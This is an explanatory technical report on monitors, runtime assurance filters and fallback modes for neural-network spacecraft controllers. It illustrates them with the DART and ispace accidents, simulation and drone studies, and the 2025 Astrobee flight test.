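Monitors have flown on spacecraft for decades, mostly to watch conventional equipment. In 2004 NASA ran a diagnosis program called Livingstone 2 on the Earth Observing One satellite. *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One* describes how the program used a model of the spacecraft to predict the effect of each command, compared the prediction with sensor readings, and worked out which part had failed if the two differed. Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that the program monitored the science instruments and the steps of taking an image.

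An earlier version flew on Deep Space 1 as part of the Remote Agent. According to *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, written by people who worked on both flights, no spacecraft project later used the technology in operations.

Stottler Henke's more recent *Dis-MAESTRO* used a similar method on a small satellite aboard the International Space Station for 18 months from February 2022. The company reports that Dis-MAESTRO detected and diagnosed faults in the satellite's power system. CySat-I provided no flight evidence. Iowa State University says the satellite left the space station in October 2024, never made contact, and re-entered the atmosphere in January 2025.

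None of these flights showed a monitor catching an error by a learned controller. The Safety Cage could have done so, but it never needed to intervene.

Recorded flight data can provide some evidence that a monitor works. *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System* describes a student rocket that crashed because of a control-system fault. When the researchers replayed the flight data through a monitor, it detected the fault early enough to have prevented the crash. This is weaker evidence than a live test, because the researchers already knew what had gone wrong when they wrote the monitor's rules.

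### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose a monitor makes one independent check a second, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so:

false alarms per year = 31.6 million × 0.000001 ≈ 32

Suppose also that one real hazard occurs each year and the monitor detects 99 per cent of such hazards. The share of alarms that are real is then:

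0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 31.6) ≈ 3 per cent

Adding rules to a monitor increases the number of false alarms. If each of CySat-I's 22 rules had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm at every five-second check, the satellite would have about 139 false alarms a year.

The same monitor can be much more useful during a dangerous manoeuvre. The table below compares the year of routine flight with a one-hour docking, assuming a real hazard occurs in one docking in 100.

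| | Year of routine flight | One-hour docking |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 31.6 million | 3,600 |
| Average number of false alarms | 32 | 0.0036 |
| Average number of real hazards | 1 | 0.01 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 3 per cent | 73 per cent |

A false alarm can waste time even if it causes no damage. *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2* reports that each time Robonaut2 froze on the space station, it stayed frozen until an operator on the ground had found the cause. An automatic response that makes sense during docking might therefore waste a lot of time in routine flight.

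Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more hazards. If sensor noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of 4.75 standard deviations gives the one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm above. Raising it to 5.41 cuts the 32 false alarms a year to about one, but a monitor that detected 99 per cent of hazards of a certain size would then detect only about 95 per cent.

Monitors can also limit false alarms by accumulating evidence over many checks. Some keep a score called a martingale, which starts at 1 and on average does not grow while the inputs stay ordinary. Without a real change, the score has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100, however long the mission lasts. But it takes time to rise after a real change. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) reports faster detection than an existing method in tests on a robot that floats on a smooth granite table.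 In these tests, researchers disturbed the robot's camera images in several ways.

### DART and the shared navigation error

Two well-documented spacecraft accidents show how a safeguard can fail when it is needed. Neither spacecraft used a learned controller, but a monitor for a learned controller could fail in the same ways.

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, in April 2005 to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. (The spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 was also called DART.) The 2005 spacecraft hit the satellite instead, and NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* explains how.

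DART's main GPS receiver gave a speed that was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. About once every three minutes, the software's estimate of position differed too much from the measurements, so the software reset itself and took in the wrong speed again. The repeated corrections used so much fuel that ground operators noticed, but DART could not receive commands.

As DART approached, it had to pass through an imaginary sphere with a radius of 6.3 metres to switch on accurate distance measurement. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. It could still use its sensor to steer accurately towards MUBLCOM, but the software had no accurate measurement of the distance to the satellite.

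DART's collision avoidance software activated 83 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data as the guidance system. At impact, DART was closing on its target at 1.5 metres per second, while its navigation system placed it 130 metres away and moving away.

This was a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a component and the safeguard meant to catch its errors. Suppose navigation fails on one mission in 100, and the safeguard independently fails on one occasion in 100. Both then fail together on one mission in 10,000. If a tenth of navigation failures also mislead the safeguard, the chance becomes:

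0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

That is about one mission in 900, or 11 times as often. If every navigation failure misleads the safeguard, as DART's did, the safeguard adds no protection against these failures.

A simple check on the GPS receiver would not have helped either, because the design requirements allowed a speed error of up to 2 metres per second, and a monitor with that threshold would have accepted the faulty reading. The preflight simulations did not reveal the problem because they modelled the receiver's speed measurements as perfect. NASA also found that the team had analysed what would happen if navigation parts stopped working, but not if they became less accurate.

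### The ispace landing and the rejected reading

In April 2023 the Japanese company ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R spacecraft on the Moon. Its software contained a filter that rejected an altitude measurement if it differed too much from the software's own estimate. Engineers had added the filter to protect the lander from a faulty sensor.

On the way to the landing site, the lander crossed a cliff about 3 kilometres high at the rim of a crater. The measured altitude rose sharply because the ground had dropped away. ispace (2023) found that the software classified this correct reading as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. SpaceNews identified the sensor as a laser rangefinder.

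The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 metre per second. By then the software had calculated an altitude of zero, but the lander was about 5 kilometres above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

ispace had changed the landing site after completing a major design review in February 2021. The later simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route, so they did not show that an ordinary approach would trigger the filter. A monitor has an operating envelope too, and engineers need to check it again whenever the mission changes.

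Both accidents involved too much confidence in the software's own estimate. NASA found that a late change to DART's settings had given the estimate too much weight compared with the measurements. With the original setting, the cycle of resets would have stopped.

### Design rules and their costs

After the DART accident, NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind have collision avoidance sensors completely independent of their main navigation sensors. Even a crude distance sensor could have shown that DART was getting closer to MUBLCOM. For a learned controller, this means the monitor should not depend on the network's own view of the world because, as Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model."

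An extra sensor adds weight, uses power and can itself fail. With only two sensors, the software can detect that they disagree but not which is wrong. A third allows a majority vote, but adds more weight, power use and another possible failure. Combining different sensors can also introduce new errors. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other objects, so it never correctly predicted her path.

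Engineers can also use diverse methods, such as checking a neural network's position estimate with a conventional calculation. ispace's filter might have accepted the correct altitude if a separate program had compared it with a map of the terrain. This approach requires building and testing more software, and its benefit is as hard to measure as the benefit of voting among separately written programs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some situations are difficult enough to make every system fail at once. They still consider diversity worthwhile as one layer of protection, since it can reduce how often a spacecraft relies on its last safeguard.

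Requiring a problem to persist before the monitor trips takes no extra hardware and removes many false alarms, but only those caused by brief errors. The disagreement in ispace's lander continued after it passed the crater rim, so a filter that waited a few seconds would probably still have rejected the sensor.

Waiting also uses time that the spacecraft may need. The inspection craft in the earlier example stopped one metre short of the space station when braking began after 20 seconds. If a monitor waited three more seconds for confirmation, the craft would need 5.29 metres to stop, and the station is only five metres away. Checking ten times a second would let the monitor get three bad readings in a row within 0.3 seconds, but a half-second sensor glitch could then trip it.

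## Overriding unsafe commands in flight

Runtime assurance combines a monitor with software that replaces or alters an untrusted controller's commands when safety requires.

One such system already protects fighter pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

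This system needs only the aircraft's path, a map of the terrain and a recovery manoeuvre that engineers have already checked. It doesn't need a model of the pilot. Engineers can use the same approach to override a neural network's unsafe commands without modelling the network.

### The Simplex design

The simplest form of runtime assurance, called Simplex, has an untrusted controller that performs well, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a switching rule that chooses between them. Engineers originally proposed it as a way to test new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. At each control step, a typical switching rule works like this:

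1. Take the current state and the command that the untrusted controller requests.
2. Predict the state one step later if the hardware carries out that command.
3. If the backup could still keep the spacecraft safe from the predicted state, pass the command on.
4. Otherwise, send the backup's command instead.

The safety argument covers only the backup and the rule, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing that argument. Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

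The argument also fails if the network can interfere with the other parts. Nesti and colleagues put the network and the other parts on one chip but separated them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The network ran in one virtual machine, while the monitor, the backup and the connections to sensors and motors ran in the other. If the network's answer arrived late, the backup could take over. They tried the design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

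Designers must also decide when the backup should give control back. An unlatched system does so as soon as the requested command is safe again. This can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, which wears out hardware. A latched system keeps the backup in charge until a set condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

The timing of the first intervention matters too. The F-16 system's developers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these flights, they concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

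### Safe sets and invariance

A switching rule that only checks whether the spacecraft has hit something will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the allowable set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set inside it. A craft one metre from a space station and closing at 4 metres per second is in the allowable set but not the safe set, because it can't avoid a collision.

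The safe set must have a property called invariance. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if:

state in the set now → state in the set at all later times

A set of states is control invariant if at least one controller can keep a spacecraft that starts in the set inside it indefinitely with the thrust available. Runtime assurance needs a control invariant set that lies within the allowable set.

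Suppose a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaches a target in a straight line, and its thrusters can push it forwards or backwards with 1 newton. Ignoring orbital motion, its greatest acceleration a is 1/12, or about 0.083 metres per second squared. From a closing speed v, it needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v² ÷ 2a = 6v²

While the craft is closing, the safe set contains every state in which the range d is at least 6v². This set is control invariant because, under full braking, each metre the craft travels also shortens its stopping distance by a metre.

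The craft is at a range of 100 metres, closing at 4 metres per second, and needs 96 metres to stop. The table shows what happens if it carries out one of three commands for the next second.

| Command for one second | Range afterwards | Closing speed afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Simplex decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust towards the target | 95.96 m | 4.08 m/s | 100.04 m | Reject |
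| Coast | 96.00 m | 4.00 m/s | 96.00 m | Allow |
| Full braking | 96.04 m | 3.92 m/s | 92.04 m | Allow |

If the software allowed the acceleration, the craft would hit the target about 40 seconds later at 0.8 metres per second, even with full braking from the next second onwards. If it coasts instead, it must then brake fully for 48 seconds to stay safe, and it has no margin because it comes to rest just as it reaches the target.

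Now suppose that the craft coasts and the navigation system reports a range of 96 metres, but the true range is 91. The backup brakes perfectly, yet the craft arrives at:

contact speed = √(4² − 2 × 91 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.9 metres per second

The switching rule made no mistake in its arithmetic. It simply applied the right formula to the wrong range.

### Barrier functions and the nearest permitted command

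Simplex can leave the network alone until the last safe moment and then brake at full power. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h of the spacecraft's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the docking craft, engineers can use:

h = √(2ad) − v

The square root is the highest speed from which the craft can still stop in the distance d, so h is how far the craft's speed is below that limit. At 100 metres and 4 metres per second, h is about 0.08 metres per second.

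The craft stays in the safe set as long as h never falls below zero. Runtime assurance software therefore limits how quickly h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

Engineers choose the positive number γ. At the edge of the safe set h is zero, so it may not fall any further, but it may fall faster when the craft has more speed to spare. For a craft of mass m, the rule becomes a limit on the thrust u towards the target:

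u ÷ m ≤ γh − a × v ÷ √(2ad)

Inside the safe set, v never exceeds √(2ad), so the last term never exceeds a, and the thruster can always supply the braking that the rule requires. Without this property, h would still measure the margin, but there would be no guarantee that the thruster could maintain it.

At 100 metres, the craft must brake with at least 0.88 newtons if γ is 0.1 per second, but it may still coast if γ is 1 per second. A smaller γ makes the intervention earlier and gentler.

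Most spacecraft have several such rules and can push in several directions. A filter then finds the permitted command closest to the one the network requested:

minimise |u − requested u|²

subject to: rate of change of hᵢ ≥ −γhᵢ for every rule i, with u within the thruster limits

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers can usually solve quickly. Suppose the network commands 1 newton of thrust towards the target and 0.5 newtons sideways. If only the closing-speed rule affects the result, the filter changes the forward thrust to 0.88 newtons of braking and leaves the sideways thrust unchanged, whereas Simplex would replace the whole command.

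The barrier rule assumes that the filter acts continuously, but a computer acts only at intervals. When γ is 1, the rule permits a thrust of 0.01 newtons towards the target at this point. If the thruster holds that command for a full second, the craft ends up 4 centimetres too close to stop in time. Engineers can avoid this by running the filter more often, choosing a smaller γ or adding a margin.

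### Four types of runtime assurance

The docking craft's safe set is explicit, meaning engineers can write it as a formula before flight. For a more complicated vehicle, they may find no such formula, or only one that excludes many safe states.

An implicit method instead simulates the backup controller during flight. It accepts a state if:

the backup's path stays in the allowable set until time T and ends in the backup set

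The backup set is a smaller region where the spacecraft can remain safely, such as a parking orbit around the target. It is essential that the simulated path end in this set. If the docking craft is 20 metres away and closing at 4 metres per second, a five-second simulation of full braking ends without a collision, but with the craft only one metre from the target and still closing at 3.6 metres per second.

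An implicit method can use a backup planner that sometimes fails to find a safe path. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, the vehicle can then follow the last path that passed the check.

Each of the two ways of defining the safe set can work with switching or with optimisation, which gives four types. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021), a US Air Force Research Laboratory study, tested all four. The last column below gives each type's average computing time relative to the fastest.

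| Type | How it checks safety | What it does with an unsafe command | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | Formula | Substitutes the backup's command | 1 |
| Explicit optimisation | Formula | Picks the nearest permitted command | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | Simulated backup path | Substitutes the backup's command | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimisation | Simulated backup path | Picks the nearest permitted command | 13.33 |

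The simulated spacecraft had the same mass and thrust as the one in the docking example, but it moved in three dimensions and the simulation included orbital motion. It started 9.85 kilometres from its target. The main controller was a conventional one that deliberately ignored two rules: a limit of 10 metres per second along each axis, and a limit that tightened as the craft approached:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.0041 × distance

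All four types enforced both limits. Explicit optimisation began to act before the craft reached the edge of the safe set, while implicit switching chattered. The two implicit types predicted motion only five seconds ahead, which would be too short for the straight-line example but was enough here because the thrusters could hold the craft to its speed limits. Ignoring orbital motion, slowing along the second limit from 10 metres per second requires about 0.04 metres per second squared of braking, half of what one thruster can provide.

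Every run began from the same starting point, so the study showed that the methods can work but not how often they fail. Dunlap and colleagues recommend optimisation for operational use where the computer is fast enough, because it interferes less with the main controller and handles several rules better.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) prefer Simplex. They point out that optimisation filters can chatter too, when small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set repeatedly turn a rule on and off. The docking simulations had no sensor noise that could have caused this chattering.

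Simplex switches to its backup controller too early if engineers can certify only a small part of the region from which the backup can recover. Jäger and colleagues enlarged this region by combining several backup controllers. On a ground robot, their switching software took at most 4.13 milliseconds per decision and kept the robot safe when they introduced faults.

### Inspection in six degrees of freedom

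The Air Force laboratory later tested filters on neural networks with a harder task. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) simulated a spacecraft that flies around a passive satellite and photographs its sunlit parts. The craft can move along three axes and turn about each of them, which gives it six degrees of freedom.

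The filter enforced nine kinds of rule at once. Some prevented collisions, excessive speed and straying more than 800 metres away. Others kept the camera away from the Sun, the battery charged and one side of the craft cool. One rule required that the craft would drift for at least 500 seconds without hitting the satellite if the thrusters suddenly failed.

The network chose a new command every ten seconds, and the filter checked it every second. The team trained ten networks with the filter and ten without, then ran each through 100 test cases. The networks trained with the filter also had it in the tests, and the others did not.

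| Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps that broke any rule | 4.736% | 0.215% |
| Time steps that broke the collision rule | 0.144% | 0% |
| Time to finish | 3,031 seconds | 3,264 seconds |
| Total change in velocity from thrusters | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Torque used | 0.019 N m | 0.061 N m |

Both groups typically completed the inspection. The filter cut the share of steps that broke a rule by about 95 per cent, but the thrusters did 46 per cent more work, which matters for a spacecraft that can't refuel.

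The remaining violations happened because the rules sometimes conflicted. For example, turning to charge the battery may also heat the side that must stay cool. The team added slack variables to every rule except the collision rule so the filter could always find an answer. These variables let the filter break a rule slightly at a heavy penalty. Most violations were of the speed limits along individual axes, which Dunlap and colleagues consider a low priority.

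The filter therefore guaranteed at most one of the nine rules, the one without slack, and only in a simulator whose physics matched the filter's model.

### The drone demonstration

In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) tested how the software handles real measurements by flying small drones along scaled-down spacecraft paths in a netted laboratory. In most runs with the filter, about 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory represented one metre in space, so a drone that wobbled by 3 centimetres was 2 metres off course on the spacecraft's scale.

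In the collision test, a conventional controller steered the craft straight at the target, and the filter had to stop it 10 metres away. In one version, the filter used the position of a simulated spacecraft while the drone copied its movements. The simulated craft stayed outside the 10-metre line, but the drone crossed it because the filter did not receive the drone's actual position.

In the other version, the filter used the drone's measured position, and both the simulated craft and the drone crossed the line. They then settled close to it and did not continue to the target, because when h is negative, −γh is positive, so the barrier rule requires h to rise, which pushes the craft back towards the safe set.

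This behaviour is useful but falls short of the mathematical guarantee. A small violation is harmless if the line includes a generous margin, but serious if the line marks the target's surface. Dunlap and colleagues suggest robust barrier functions, which allow for disturbances.

The team also added the filter to a neural network that had trained without it. The filter often intervened to enforce speed limits, which moved the craft into a slightly smaller orbit. The craft used less fuel but did not inspect all the points.

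When the network received real measurements, its thrust commands became erratic and the drone drifted towards the laboratory wall. A separate filter, designed around the drone's own motion, prevented a crash. The spacecraft filter could not have done so, because its rules did not include the wall.

### Computing time on space processors

A filter must finish its calculation before the next command is due. Spacecraft processors are often slower than ordinary ones because they must withstand radiation. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) timed inspection networks and optimisation filters on three commercial processors and one radiation-tolerant processor. They estimated that the inspection task needs at most ten updates a second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each.

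On the radiation-tolerant processor, the neural network never took more than 0.16 milliseconds. From safe starting states, the slowest explicit filter calculation took 0.40 milliseconds and the slowest implicit one took 8.72 milliseconds.

The team also tried a version of the filter designed for less frequent updates. It usually took 4 to 15 milliseconds, but it solves a harder type of optimisation problem, and in some cases it had not finished when the team stopped it after 60 seconds. A craft closing at 4 metres per second would travel 240 metres in that time.

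A filter's rare delays matter more than its average computation time. On one commercial processor, the explicit filter usually took about 4 milliseconds but once took 148, which is over the limit. This happened in a set of tests that included unsafe starting states, where a quick answer matters most. A few thousand tests cannot prove that the filter will never take longer. A spacecraft therefore needs a command ready, such as the next step of the last backup path that passed the check, for when the filter misses its deadline.

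### Several spacecraft

Filters become harder to design when several spacecraft work together, because the safety of each depends on what the others do. Suppose two copies of the docking craft approach each other, each at 2 metres per second. If both brake, they need 48 metres between them. If only one brakes, it has to stop and then back away until it matches the other's speed, so they need 96 metres. A filter that assumes both will brake can therefore let them get twice as close, but it fails if one of them doesn't.

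A centralised filter solves one problem for all the spacecraft and chooses commands that are safe together. With decentralised filters, each spacecraft solves its own problem. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) compared the two in many randomised simulations and found no failures with the centralised filter but some with decentralised ones.

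The centralised filter needs current information from every craft and a reliable way to send commands back. A broken radio link could disable it, so each craft would still need some protection of its own.

The number of rules also grows quickly with the number of spacecraft, because any pair could collide. Three spacecraft form three pairs, while ten form 45. Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, trained groups of inspection craft with filters on. They gave each network a fixed number of distance readings, similar to those from a laser scanner, so the same network could work in groups of different sizes. Their filters again used slack variables, because it may be impossible to satisfy every rule in a large set at once.

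### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee depends on five assumptions, none of which concern the network. The table applies them to the docking craft at the edge of its safe set, 96 metres from the target and closing at 4 metres per second. In each of the first four rows, the backup brakes as hard as it can.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | The craft's mass is 13 kg, not 12 | Contact at 1.1 m/s |
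| Disturbances stay within a known bound | An unexpected force accelerates the craft towards the target by 0.01 m/s² | Contact at 1.4 m/s |
| The state estimate is accurate | The true range is 91 m | Contact at 0.9 m/s |
| The actuators work | The thruster delivers 0.9 N, not 1 N | Contact at 1.3 m/s |
| The filter problem has a solution | Another rule forbids firing exhaust at the target, so the craft can't brake | Contact at 4 m/s |

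Engineers can handle bounded errors by shrinking the safe set. If the range may be wrong by 5 metres, they can subtract 5 metres from every reading. At a measured range of 100 metres, this lowers the speed limit only from 4.08 to 3.98 metres per second. But at 5 metres the limit falls to zero, so the craft can never dock. Docking therefore requires a sensor that becomes more accurate at close range.

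Margins do not help with errors outside the expected bound. If the filter and the network use the same faulty navigation data, as DART's guidance and collision avoidance did, the filter may approve a command that leads to a collision. A filter that relies on braking also fails if a thruster stops working completely. The inspection study's drift rule protects better against this failure because it keeps the craft on paths that are safe for 500 seconds without thrust.

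Engineers can decide in advance which rules may be broken when rules conflict. In the last row of the table, letting some exhaust reach the target is probably better than hitting it at 4 metres per second.

### Decisions from incomplete measurements

Most runtime assurance guarantees assume the spacecraft's state is known, but a real filter has to work from incomplete and noisy measurements. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines when a guarantee can still hold for every possible controller with such measurements.

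They found a problem with filters that test one proposed command at a time. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5 per cent of the time. If the controller can keep proposing different unsafe commands until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This is 40 per cent for ten proposals and 92 per cent for 50. The controller doesn't need to be malicious, because ordinary retries have the same effect. This matters most for planners that submit a new plan after each rejection, including those built on language models.

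The remedy is to work out the whole set of permitted commands before considering any proposal, and to control the chance that the set contains even one unsafe command. The controller can then choose freely within the set. A barrier-function filter already works this way when its model and state estimate are correct. Wan and colleagues prove that, if the controller has no other route to the hardware:

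chance of breaking a safety rule ≤ sum over all steps of (chance that the permitted set contains an unsafe command) + η

Here η is the remaining chance that the backup or the analysis behind it fails. This limit stays the same if engineers replace the network during the mission. But a one-in-a-million risk at each one-second step adds up to about 1 per cent over a three-hour approach.

A second result limits what any filter can do with poor measurements. Suppose two possible states require different decisions, and let δ measure how well the measurements distinguish them, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then:

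α + β + δ ≥ 1

α is the chance of permitting something unsafe, and β is the chance of failing to permit a useful action that is safe. In the docking example, coasting for a second is safe at 100 metres but not at 95. If a camera can barely tell these ranges apart, so that δ is 0.2, and engineers allow an α of only 0.01, then β is at least 0.79. The filter must refuse to let the craft coast at least 79 per cent of the time when coasting is actually safe.

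Improving the filter's software cannot remove this trade-off while the measurements stay the same. Engineers must either use a better sensor, add a manoeuvre that reveals more about the range, or accept a very cautious spacecraft.

### Training with the filter on or adding it later

Engineers can train a network with the filter running or add the filter afterwards. In the six-degree-of-freedom study, networks trained with the filter inspected almost every point from the start of training. The filter prevented the crashes, dead batteries and long drifts that ended runs without it early, so these networks had more time to practise the task. By the end of training, the networks trained without the filter could also complete the task.

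Adding the filter later lets engineers use an existing network, but that network has the same problem as InnoCube's first one, which flew with limits it had not been trained with. This problem may also explain why the filtered drone missed some inspection points.

The main worry about training with the filter on is that the network may come to depend on it. At 100 metres and 4 metres per second, with γ at 0.1, the filter turns both a request for full thrust towards the target and a request for 0.5 newtons of braking into 0.88 newtons of braking. A reward based on the craft's motion therefore does not favour the safer request. In the inspection study, the training algorithm learned from the network's original request even when the filter had changed it.

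The more often a network relies on the filter, the more dangerous any weakness in the filter becomes. Suppose the filter fails independently once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The chance of an uncorrected unsafe command during a mission is 0.01 per cent if the network needs the filter once, but about 1 per cent if it needs it 100 times.

Dunlap and colleagues tested each network only in the arrangement it had trained in, so the inspection study did not measure dependence. Its results also can't show how much of the extra fuel use came from the networks' learned behaviour and how much from the filter's corrections. Testing both groups of networks with and without the filter would help separate these effects.

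A sensible compromise is to train with the filter on but subtract reward whenever it changes a command, subtracting more for larger changes. The two requests in the docking example would then earn different rewards, which would encourage the network to brake before the filter had to. Engineers could check whether this worked by switching the filter off in simulation and counting how many more rules the network broke.

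## Fallback modes when the learned controller is cut off

A filter can correct individual commands, but sometimes a monitor has to cut off the learned controller altogether. The spacecraft then needs a fallback mode that works immediately, often with the original fault still present. A fallback that is safe in one phase of a mission can destroy the spacecraft in another.

### Choosing a fallback

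| Fallback | What must still work | When it is a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| A proven controller continues the task | Navigation, and thrusters or wheels | Bad navigation data caused the trouble |
| Hold position or retreat | The same, plus fuel and a clear path | During a landing or a braking burn |
| Idle, with no commands to wheels or thrusters | Almost nothing, for a while | The spacecraft is heading for an obstacle or needs to face the Sun |
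| Safe mode | A Sun sensor, basic attitude control and a radio | The task cannot wait for the ground |

Switching to a proven controller interrupts the mission least, but that controller relies on most of the equipment the learned one was using. Few spacecraft can idle for long, although idling requires almost no equipment. InnoCube can because it generates enough power even while tumbling.

### Safe mode step by step

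Safe mode keeps the spacecraft powered, at a stable temperature and in contact until the ground can help. A typical entry goes like this:

1. The onboard software stops the stored command sequence, so that no old command can interfere.
2. It turns off the science instruments and other equipment that the spacecraft can do without.
3. It turns the solar panels towards the Sun.
4. It switches the radio to a slow signal that Earth can receive even if the antenna points poorly.
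5. It waits while operators find the cause and restore normal operations in stages.

The slow signal in safe mode makes diagnosis harder. After a computer reboot put Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter into safe mode, it transmitted at only 40 bits per second, according to *Orbiter puts itself into precautionary mode*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). At that rate, one megabyte takes more than two days to send. Operators later raised the rate more than 10,000-fold.

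Some spacecraft have several safe modes, each needing less information than the one before. *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999) describes those of NEAR, a NASA spacecraft sent to the asteroid Eros. In Earth-safe mode, NEAR faced its panels towards the Sun and rolled until an antenna pointed at Earth, so it needed Earth's position. In the lowest mode, it only had to find the Sun. It then rotated once every three hours around the line to the Sun, which swept the antenna past Earth, until operators commanded it to stop.

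### Layers of fault protection

Designers have spacecraft try smaller responses before entering safe mode. Jones, Fretz and colleagues (2019) explain in *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* how this works on Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere and is often out of contact when closest to the Sun.

If the software can trace a fault to one subsystem, it makes a simple local correction and the spacecraft keeps working. Safe mode is for critical faults, which persist, have no identified cause and threaten the mission immediately. The designers listed nine conditions that indicate a critical fault and matched them to three safe modes. Seven concern power or heat, such as a low battery or sunlight reaching the wrong part of the spacecraft. The other two are a main processor that keeps restarting and a command-loss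 timer that runs out.

A spacecraft with a learned controller can use three layers of fallback. A filter corrects a bad command, a standard controller takes over if the problem continues, and the spacecraft enters safe mode if the standard controller also fails. Each layer needs time to work before the next one acts, and all three must finish within the time to criticality, which is the time left before serious harm. If that time is 60 seconds and safe mode takes 40 seconds to establish, the filter and standard controller have a combined 20 seconds to work.

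Parker's engineers chose the responses using a failure mode analysis like InnoCube's, which also covered failures of the safety monitors. Jones and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis normally considers one failure at a time, so it misses harm caused by several failures together. A safety limit set too low and a faulty script combined to harm NEAR in this way in 1998.

### The Astrobee test

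On 27 May 2025, a fallback took over from a neural network that was controlling an Astrobee robot on the International Space Station. Astrobee is about 30 centimetres wide and moves by blowing air with fans. A US Naval Research Laboratory team had replaced only the part of its software that calculates force and torque with the network, and had kept the standard controller on board.

Stewart and colleagues trained the network with a reward that depended on its distance from the goal:

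reward = scale × (1 − tanh(error ÷ tolerance))

The position tolerance was 10 centimetres, the error that Astrobee's own software accepts. A robot exactly at its goal earned the full reward, a robot at the edge of the tolerance earned 24 per cent of it, and a robot half a metre away earned almost nothing. A similar term covered orientation, with a tolerance of 20 degrees. The first level of training had one fixed goal, and a simulated robot moved up a level after keeping its reward high enough for 16 seconds.

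In a simulation of the station, the standard controller finished an undocking manoeuvre closer to the goal than the network did. The network overshot slightly, drifted more sideways and rotated noticeably off the correct orientation.

The team then tested a real Astrobee at NASA's Ames Research Center, where it floated on a cushion of air above a granite table two metres square. The robot could slide in two directions and turn about one axis, so the test covered only three of its six kinds of movement. When told to move 30 centimetres, it again drifted sideways and turned, but stayed within the tolerances. It also undocked with its robotic arm attached, which changed its mass.

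Chapin and colleagues had about seven minutes for the flight test and fitted in eight manoeuvres:

1. Undock by moving half a metre.
2. Turn 20 degrees in one direction.
3. Turn 20 degrees in the other.
4. Move another half metre.
5. Move to a point in front of the dock.
6. Try to dock, which failed.
7. Move back to the point in front of the dock.
8. Try to dock again, which succeeded.

During the first docking attempt, the onboard software detected that the position error had passed its limit and automatically returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. GovCIO Media & Research's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* quotes a team member as saying that an excessive orientation error would also have triggered the switch. A human operator then started the second attempt, and the robot docked while the station was out of contact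 with the ground. If the first failure had happened during that loss of contact, only the onboard switch could have responded.

The laboratory's press release does not mention the failed docking. Winget (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt". The failed docking is arguably the flight's most useful result, because it showed an automatic cut-off working on a learned controller in space.

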